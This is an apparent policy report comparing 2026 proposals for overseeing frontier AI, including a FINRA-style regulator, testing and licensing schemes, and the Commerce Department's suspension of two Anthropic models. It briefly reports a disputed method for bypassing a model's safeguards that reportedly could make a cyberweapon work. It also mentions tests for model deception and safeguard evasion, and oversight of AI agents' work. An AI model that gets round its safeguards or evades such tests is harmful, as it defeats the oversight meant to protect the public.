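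Google's plan does not explicitly give anyone the power to block a release. Google writes that the FARO could "verify" a lab's safety practices before a launch, which might mean that the lab has to wait for an answer. But the only step it describes before a launch is the developer's own attestation. In the longer term, labs "could be required" to submit models to audits of substance as well as procedure, but Google does not specify what would happen if a model failed.

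Suppose again that a developer finds its new model can help someone design a pathogen. It applies the safeguards its own framework requires, attests that it has done so, and releases the model in April. If the last yearly audit ended in March, the next one is 11 months away. The auditor works from a predefined set of documents, and the developer may correct any problems before the report is final. The report goes to the FARO in confidence, so customers and the public never see it. Because the audit is procedural, the auditor would have no violation to report if the developer had followed its framework, even if that framework was too lax.

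Keeping audit reports confidential can prevent attackers from learning about weaknesses they could use. OpenAI and Anthropic would address this risk by letting developers redact what they publish, whereas Google would publish nothing from the audit.

### Hassabis's required test

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay Hassabis published on July 14, 2026, proposes a "Standards Body" modeled on FINRA. It is a personal statement, so it does not commit Google, but it goes further than the company's paper in several ways.

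The body would test the models with federal agencies and the national laboratories, whereas Google's FARO would at first rely on auditors who read documents. It would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. The last two are part of the loss-of-control problem, which Google's threshold omits. Labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

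At first, developers would share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab could share its model a week before launch and still take part. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would work much like a release license, except that a private body under federal oversight would do the testing. It could also apply to foreign and open-weight models.

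Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Google's paper contains no similar proposal, and it lists "speed to market in a global race" among the factors the regulator's board should weigh.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Among rivals, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman called it "thoughtful", according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who had generally opposed anything resembling licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Treasury secretary had helped to develop a similar plan, which was then under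 White House review.

### How FINRA supervises brokers

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. This arrangement dates from 1938, when Congress extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges. Congress's stated reason, which FINRA quotes, was that direct regulation would require a much larger SEC and a great deal of public money.

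A firm that wants to trade securities for customers has to join FINRA, which had 3,184 member firms and almost 640,000 registered representatives in 2025. Members fund it through fees, and FINRA (2023) told Congress that it must file any new or changed fee with the SEC. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is nearly as large as the SEC's.

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student who proposed a similar body for AI two months before Google did, describes the rest of the system in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). FINRA drafts rules on matters such as fraud, record keeping and the treatment of customers. Major changes need public comment and then SEC approval, a process that often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can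 fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it, or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts that year's fines at $74.2 million, less than 6 percent of FINRA's budget. Brad Bennett, who once ran enforcement at FINRA, thinks the fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by the consulting firm SLCG of FINRA's power to label brokerages as high-risk. FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

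Members of both parties also questioned whether FINRA should exist at a House hearing in March 2026 (Rozen 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*). Representative Lisa McClain objected that it had outgrown the role Congress gave it. In *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation*, an overview for Congress, Su (2025) writes that the industry's knowledge makes self-regulation efficient, but that someone has to make sure the industry does not use its delegated power at the public's expense.

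### Which of FINRA's powers carry over

| Feature | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Follows from developing a frontier model; no penalty for staying out | Voluntary testing at first; later a condition of the US market |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent and industry directors, no ratio | Independent majority, with open-source representatives |
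| Checks | Its own staff examine firms | Outside auditors review documents | The body tests models with federal agencies |
| Fines | Yes | None specified | None specified |
| Exclusion from the market | Yes, for firms and individuals | None specified | Yes, for models that fail, once testing is compulsory |
| Government supervisor | The SEC, which can change its rules | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, no agency named |
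| Appeals | To FINRA, the SEC and a federal court | None specified | None specified |

Google's FARO would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, and would have a roughly similar board, but it would have none of the penalties that make brokers obey FINRA. Google may expect Congress to add them, since it says the bodies it cites as precedents enforce binding rules. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) calls enforcement the least developed part of the other proposals of this kind, because they do not explain who checks compliance or what happens when a developer violates a decision.

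Hassabis's required test does not fit the FINRA model well. FINRA mostly monitors how firms behave while they do business and does not have to approve each trade beforehand. A body that decides whether a product may enter the market is closer to the FDA, so FINRA's experience offers little guidance on the hardest part of the job, deciding what counts as a pass.

Neither plan can create a body with FINRA's authority without legislation. Thomas explains that a statute would have to make membership compulsory, exempt safety coordination from antitrust law and make the rules binding. The government would also have to approve the rules, since the Constitution limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give a private group. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from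 companies that followed the agreement's standards.

### Five members instead of 3,184

A FARO might begin with about five members. Thomas expected perhaps a dozen.

A regulator funded by only a few companies would depend heavily on each of them. Suppose the body had a budget of $100 million a year, roughly what a draft House bill implied for CAISI, and five companies shared it equally. Each would pay $20 million, so losing one would cost the body a fifth of its income. That is enough to pay 20 engineers at the $1 million a year that Thomas gives as a benchmark for a good AI engineer. FINRA would lose about 0.03 percent of its income if an average member left.

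Expulsion is also harder to use against AI developers. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, its customers can move to one of thousands of others. Expelling one of five AI developers would remove a large part of the market, perhaps including a supplier to the military, so the regulator would face heavy pressure not to do it. The other four developers would gain from the decision, so even a justified expulsion might look like an attack by competitors.

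Thomas sees advantages in having only a handful of AI labs to supervise. The public and the supervisor can watch them closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. Rivals also have reasons to want each other examined, because any given rule burdens some of them more than others. This scrutiny should help against a single careless company, but it would not help against a lax rule that suits all five.

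The main safeguard would be the board. In April Thomas proposed giving every member firm a seat. By July he wanted members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, with two or three more independents than industry governors, though he accepted that each founding company might need its own seat at first. With five industry seats there would be seven or eight independents, so the companies, voting together, would need only two of them for a majority. Thomas would also require each independent governor to have majority support from the industry governors before taking a seat. He intends this to produce people the industry respects, but it would let three companies out of five block a candidate they considered too strict.

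### The dispute over standards and independence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research group LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests. But he said in Kahn's article that the plan still needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory tests, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis does not say when the tests would become compulsory or who would decide that they are good enough. The labs would help write the early tests, and any lab that opposed compulsory testing could argue that the tests were not yet reliable. A statute could set a deadline or give the decision to the supervising agency.

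Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and technology at the University of Alabama, objects to how Google separates its two kinds of AI. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) argues that existing laws require a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, and that many harms from AI have none of these. A chatbot that summarizes a local newspaper's reporting may take away the paper's readers and advertising without clearly copying any article. Google's plan would leave that harm to existing laws, while the new regulator dealt with weapons and cyberattacks.

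Walker had defended the division a few days earlier in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He called child safety, the future of work and similar issues "fairly traditional questions", for which Congress could update existing law. A narrow remit is sensible for a body of weapons and security specialists, who would have no special insight into newspaper advertising. But that does not make the older laws adequate, and Gondwe's example suggests that some are not.

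Gondwe's criticism of the FARO itself is harder to answer. If its board must weigh speed to market, a director who wants to delay a model on incomplete evidence can be accused of harming the country's position in the AI race. He wants a board with a majority of public-interest directors, legally required funding that an independent party administers, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies.

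*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes separating the FARO's functions. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would fund shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This would remove the conflict of interest where it does the most damage, but the standards would need another source of funding, and Thomas favors industry money partly because appropriations from Congress are unreliable.

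Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to guarantee access for several years, including to models they use only internally, so that no lab could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. They warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would, unlike FINRA, be a prime target for spies. They partly support Google on timing, though a yearly audit is far from the continuous monitoring they want. Because the science of testing is immature, they would certify that monitoring and a company's procedures before trusting a single test of a single model.

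In the podcast, Kevin Frazier asked Walker whether the FARO might become a "regulatory moat" that protects big companies. Walker called this the right kind of question and said the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but he offered no specific safeguard, such as a ratio of directors. Thomas responds more fully to the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying and that a supervised body would at least move that influence into a formal process with public comment. He adds that compliance would cost little compared with the billions spent on training frontier models.

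Frazier also asked why Google did not support a kill switch after the attack on Hugging Face. Walker answered that the FARO would complement testing by classified agencies and the national laboratories, and that the goal was to build models safe enough never to reach a "break glass" moment. This answer supports investing in prevention but leaves open who could act if prevention failed.

Google's plan places no duties on data center operators as such, and discusses their sites mainly in terms of electricity supply. Thomas would involve them in two ways. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the regulator, making it less dependent on any one developer, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Cloud providers also could not offer a closed foreign model until the regulator had certified it. Google would therefore pay the levy as a cloud company and be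 bound by the rules as a developer, while also voting for some of the people who write those rules.

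## What the US government did with the 2026 proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the companies' plans. The federal government had a voluntary process for reviewing new models, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors. In June, the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. A proposed regulator and a Senate bill were unfinished.

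### The executive order of June 2

After Anthropic announced Mythos, some White House officials considered licensing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing AI models much as the FDA reviews new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, was much milder. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, possibly well before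 the public does.

An earlier draft of the order had a longer review period. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared this would delay their products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, or releasing models. But the order does not change agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such authority ten days later.

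The order uses a capability threshold, as Altman had preferred in 2023. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model is covered but may not learn exactly how the government decided. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

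The review process most resembles the first stage of Hassabis's plan, which he published six weeks later. OpenAI's blueprint, dated the same day as the order, would have made the government's evaluation mandatory.

Officials were still negotiating the details in July. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described talks about benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models in the United States and abroad. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was nearly final by July 29, but that it was still unclear which models it covered and whether it was truly voluntary. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework.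 The order was still in effect in December.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, while a smaller group had access to Mythos, which lacked some of them. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use either one. The rule applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

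The dispute was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the method, that the method could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

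Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different account, saying the company had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. It also argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

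Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026) adds in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to require a license again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. These terms are much like the conditions of a license.

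Anthropic complied with the letter but did not accept it as a good precedent. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On June 30 it called for a standard way to assess and respond to serious vulnerabilities in advanced models, and said it would develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

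### How an export rule became a power to block

US law already requires licenses for some exports. The Commerce Department can extend this requirement to a particular company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export.

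Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The legal basis for this use is uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

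Even if the models are controlled technology, using them may not be an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but not the model's parameters. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of its answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the deemed export rule does not cover compiled software.

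Rozenshtein thinks the government plausibly had the authority, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the government had the authority.

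| | The June 12 letter | A license with published criteria and an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | One company, for two named models | Every developer above a threshold |
| When it applies | After release | Before training or release |
| What the company must show | The letter set no test | It meets requirements known in advance |
| How the company can object | By negotiating, or by suing over whether export law applies | By appealing the decision under the published criteria |

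Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. OpenAI wanted CAISI to test models without any power to block them, but Commerce itself had that power and used it in June.

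The letter let the government act quickly, which matters if a model is dangerous, but published rules can allow that too. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes emergency orders that take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court could uphold an order only if there were substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. Under that rule, the restrictions on Fable and Mythos would have ended at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless officials had gone to court.

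### How often the government delayed releases

On June 26 OpenAI also held back a model, releasing GPT-5.6 only to approved partners because the government had asked it to, according to eNCA's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026). "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request, though the company considered the request excessive.

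Kessler's testimony helps explain why a company might agree to such requests. When a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. A company can legally decline the voluntary review, but it risks getting a letter from Commerce like the one Anthropic received.

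ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it does not say how many releases or which models. The known cases from June involve two companies, so the letter to Anthropic was not the government's only intervention, but these cases do not show how often it has intervened since. There seems to be no public count, and one would be hard to compile because a company that agrees to a delay before announcing a release date may never have to disclose the delay.

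### The Treasury's plan for a regulator

Companies' complaints about these improvised restrictions helped another proposal gain support. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent AI regulator, modeled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted more predictable treatment. Both industries would help set the safety standards.

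The plan closely resembles Google's FARO and Hassabis's Standards Body, but it would give more influence to financial firms, which have a direct interest in preventing cyberattacks. Bloomberg did not learn which tests the regulator would run or how it would be funded, so the regulator, unlike FINRA, might not have relied entirely on industry funding.

The SEC was probably chosen to supervise AI developers because, as Fortune (2026) explained, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. But that authority was written for the securities industry, and the SEC would have little experience judging whether a model is dangerous.

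The administration drafted an executive order to create the regulator and circulated it internally. By late August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, and it was apparently still stalled in December.

### The Senate draft

Unlike the June order, the Senate bill would give the government legal power to block models. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated the bill. As Stan described the draft in September, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

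The draft most resembles Anthropic's June framework. It appears to let the government act first and make the company go to court to challenge the action, the reverse of Anthropic's October draft. It would also override state AI laws, as OpenAI and Google wanted. Cruz's role is notable because he had invited Altman to condemn prior government approval at the 2025 hearing. A power to block particular models is narrower than prior approval, but it could still keep a finished model from the public.

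The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, which is close to OpenAI's proposal for CAISI. Cruz canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess to focus on child safety, then said in September that he might hold one. Negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

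### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

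The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
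| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also start before there is much to audit, because the internal standards are due a month after the auditor deadline.

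The Accord most closely resembles the first phase of Google's plan, but it has no FARO to receive the audits. OpenAI's blueprint would have required yearly audits by law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it.

### Data center operators

None of these measures is known to impose duties on companies for operating data centers. The June order creates a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The Commerce letter was addressed to Anthropic. The reported terms of the Treasury plan and the Senate draft concern AI developers and their models. Google and Meta, which run large data centers, signed the Accord, but their promises concern model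 safety. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, have not signed it.

The House bill on remote access could affect data center operators more directly. If it became law, Commerce might be able to require a license when a cloud company rents export-controlled chips to a foreign customer. That would go further than the customer checks Commerce proposed in 2024.

Data center operators can still affect what happens to a model. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic's computing power, reportedly helped start the government's action against Fable and Mythos. Microsoft's 2023 plan included a duty to share information about threats, but Amazon was under no such duty. Anthropic, rather than Amazon, had to shut the models off.

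## What the companies offered and what they left out

Of the five main plans, only OpenAI's and Microsoft's from 2023 would require developers to get a license for a frontier model, and only Microsoft's would also license data centers. In 2026, the companies wrote much more about auditors, reports and state law, but none of them asked for developers to be licensed.

In the table, OpenAI's 2023 column covers Altman's spoken testimony and the founders' post on superintelligence. Anthropic's column covers its June framework, but not the weaker draft bill or Amodei's later essays.

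| | OpenAI, 2023 | Microsoft, 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Google, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Preferably capability, above GPT-4's level | Compute at first, then capability; no figures | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Capability; no levels given | 10²⁶ FLOP at first, then capability |
| Duty before training | Get a license | Notify the regulator and use a licensed site | None for a particular training run | None for a particular training run | None for a particular training run |
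| Duty before release | Pass required tests | Test the model and get a license to deploy it | Publish test results with the release | Submit to a CAISI evaluation and publish the findings | Attest to the FARO that it followed its own framework |
| Power to block | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license | Yes, by refusing a license | Suggested, after one of four violations | No | None stated |
| Duties on data center operators | None; authorities might track computing power | License, security, safety brakes | None; the developer must secure the sites it uses | None | None for AI safety |
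| Customer checks by cloud providers | None | In sensitive cases | None | None | None |
| Penalties | Loss of the license | None specified | Fines that grow with global revenue; bans on further releases | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | None specified |
| Who pays for testing | Not specified | Not specified | Government or pooled industry money suggested | Government for CAISI's tests; developers for yearly audits | Industry |
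| Preemption of state law | Not addressed | Not addressed | Only under an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Yes, for frontier safety risks | Federal lead on national security; no explicit request |

Some entries in the 2023 columns are blank because Altman was answering questions at a hearing and because states had hardly any rules on frontier models for Congress to preempt.

The row on training changed most. In 2026 none of these three companies asked for a duty that applies before a particular training run begins. Meta, which is not in the table, offered more here, although it rejects review before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it would have developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. OpenAI's June blueprint rules out giving CAISI the power to halt a release. Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI has not addressed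 this question, which is true of the OpenAI documents they used.

### What became of the data center license

No developer's 2026 plan includes a data center license. Google wants new federal law on data centers, but to deal with electricity. The company supports writing into law a White House pledge meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off other customers' bills, and it wants faster permits for power plants and transmission lines.

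None of the three plans explains the omission. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never proposed the license; only Microsoft did, and it has not published a comparable plan since.

The data center license also lost much of its purpose. Microsoft had wanted data center operators to check that developers held a model license, but the companies stopped asking for model licenses. Operators could still have reported large training runs, so this does not explain why the reporting disappeared too.

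Commercial priorities may have mattered as well. By 2025 Altman's main message to Congress about data centers was that the country needed many more, and a site license would have added another approval to wait for. Finally, the 2026 plans deal with a handful of well-known developers, whom a government can question directly, while a data center license would help most with developers that officials don't know about.

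The advocacy group ARI does not propose a data center license either, so the companies' interests cannot be the whole explanation.

Recent proposals have shifted toward licensing or certifying the organizations that audit AI models, without requiring licenses for the companies that train them. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors of large frontier developers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Anthropic suggests exploring licenses for evaluators, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI certify them.

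### Two schemes from outside the industry

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed design for approval regulation, in which a license depends on experiments. The design adapts the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft, and it applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a "Training Authorization". It describes the model and the schedule, predicts how the model's abilities will grow, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
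2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions of legal use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

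The predictions partly make up for having no model to test before training. For example, a developer might predict that its model will not be able to help someone design a pathogen. If a test halfway through training shows that it already can, the regulator learns that the prediction was wrong while the developer can still stop training. Microsoft's "checkpoints" are the closest any company came to proposing this.

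*Certified Safe* says the scheme's main challenges include writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments. It recommends starting work on both well before any law takes effect.

Drug regulation shows how much depends on the details of an approval law. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse one. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended this to 180 days and required evidence that a drug works. OpenAI's 2026 plan would also give the government a deadline, but CAISI could not refuse a model even if it finished its review on time.

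AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* emphasizes that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove a product is safe, instead of leaving officials to find the harm. OpenAI's and Microsoft's licenses would have required the same of AI developers. Under the three companies' 2026 plans, however, a developer with inconclusive evidence of safety could usually go ahead.

ARI's August 2026 blueprint is easier to compare with those plans because it does not require a license. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, and government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually help check compliance, but only the government could judge the framework itself. The regulator could change the technical standards but could not allow a smaller margin of safety than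 before.

The companies' proposals do not include this second judgment. Under OpenAI's proposal, auditors would check each year whether a developer meets the federal requirements and follows the framework it wrote. Under Anthropic's, evaluators could dispute a developer's conclusions about risk, but no agency would set a minimum standard for all frameworks. Google expects its proposed FARO to develop common standards later, with industry funding.

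ARI also proposes firmer rules for paying private examiners. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no examining firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but none of the companies' plans has an expiry date.

In other respects the companies ask for more than ARI does. ARI would cover only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI would therefore exempt a large company whose biggest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Anthropic's framework would cover it. Anthropic would also have evaluators publish their reviews, which ARI does not require of its examiners. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized evaluation. In 2023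 Microsoft proposed duties for data center operators that have no equivalent in ARI's blueprint.

### Withdrawing a license or closing a site

Neither Altman nor Microsoft worked out what would happen the day after a regulator withdrew a license.

Microsoft's plan would allow frontier models to run only at licensed data centers. If a regulator withdrew a center's license because of poor security, every frontier model there would have to stop or move, including those of developers who had done nothing wrong. A power company using AI at the site would need a replacement at once. Someone would also have to protect or destroy the copies of models left on the machines. Operators would know that these consequences might make a regulator reluctant to withdraw a license.

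Microsoft may have left these details for later, since it described its ideas as early. The companies' 2026 plans largely avoid the problem because they don't include licenses. Anthropic's plan comes closest to addressing it because it suggests ways to block or restrict models. ARI proposes an emergency power that would let senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall the model from service. ARI also wants work to stop while a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

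None of these powers would recover an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Khan points out a related gap in OpenAI's plan for incident reports, because a developer cannot observe what happens to an open-weight model after release and so may have nothing to report.

In June, the government placed restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI without a settled procedure. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls these restrictions a de facto licensing scheme. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a new law will achieve little unless Congress also limits the export-control power behind the letter to Anthropic, because officials could ignore the new process and send another letter. The Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Google, published the article. Beier and MacCarthy would require a license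 for every frontier model, based on independent audits, but would treat a submitted audit as approved after a set time.

None of the three companies' June plans would limit the export-control power. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs before the letter. Google published its plan on June 25, while Fable was still offline.

### Liability for harm

Anthropic's framework is the clearest on liability. Complying with federal rules would give a developer no immunity, safe harbor or presumption in its favor, and injured people could still sue under state law. ARI proposes almost the same terms.

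OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which does not rule out narrower ones. Khan objects that OpenAI ties accountability to severe harm, whereas legal liability usually depends on whether the defendant was careless. She writes that to make the principle work, Congress would have to define the standard of care, decide who may sue, and settle whether following the federal rules is a full defense or only evidence of care.

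For example, suppose CAISI advises a developer to delay a model, the developer releases it anyway, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could cite CAISI's published warning, but it would still have to convince a court that the developer was careless and should pay for what the criminal did. The developer might also argue that federal law now displaces the state law behind the claim, since OpenAI does not specify whether preemption would cover private lawsuits.

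Google's section on frontier models does not discuss who pays for harm, and Microsoft's licensing chapter mostly relies on existing laws covering AI applications. None of the five plans requires developers to carry insurance, so a company could owe victims more than it can pay. These gaps probably exist in part because liability is mostly state law, while the plans mainly assign work to federal agencies.

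### Models used only inside the company

Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's periodic assessments would give outsiders some information about models that a company uses only internally. But Anthropic's reports could be six months apart, so a new model could help build its successor before the next report was due. Google's plan covers internal use less, since its main check comes just before a public launch.

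ARI treats internal use as deployment, so its standards and emergency powers would cover models that developers use internally. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems use to work on their own and the share of their output that people examine. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to a lab's code in a day and employees examined 200 of them, the share examined would be 2 percent. The government would also want to know whether employees can intervene before the lab uses the agents' work, and whether they have enough time and information to judge it.

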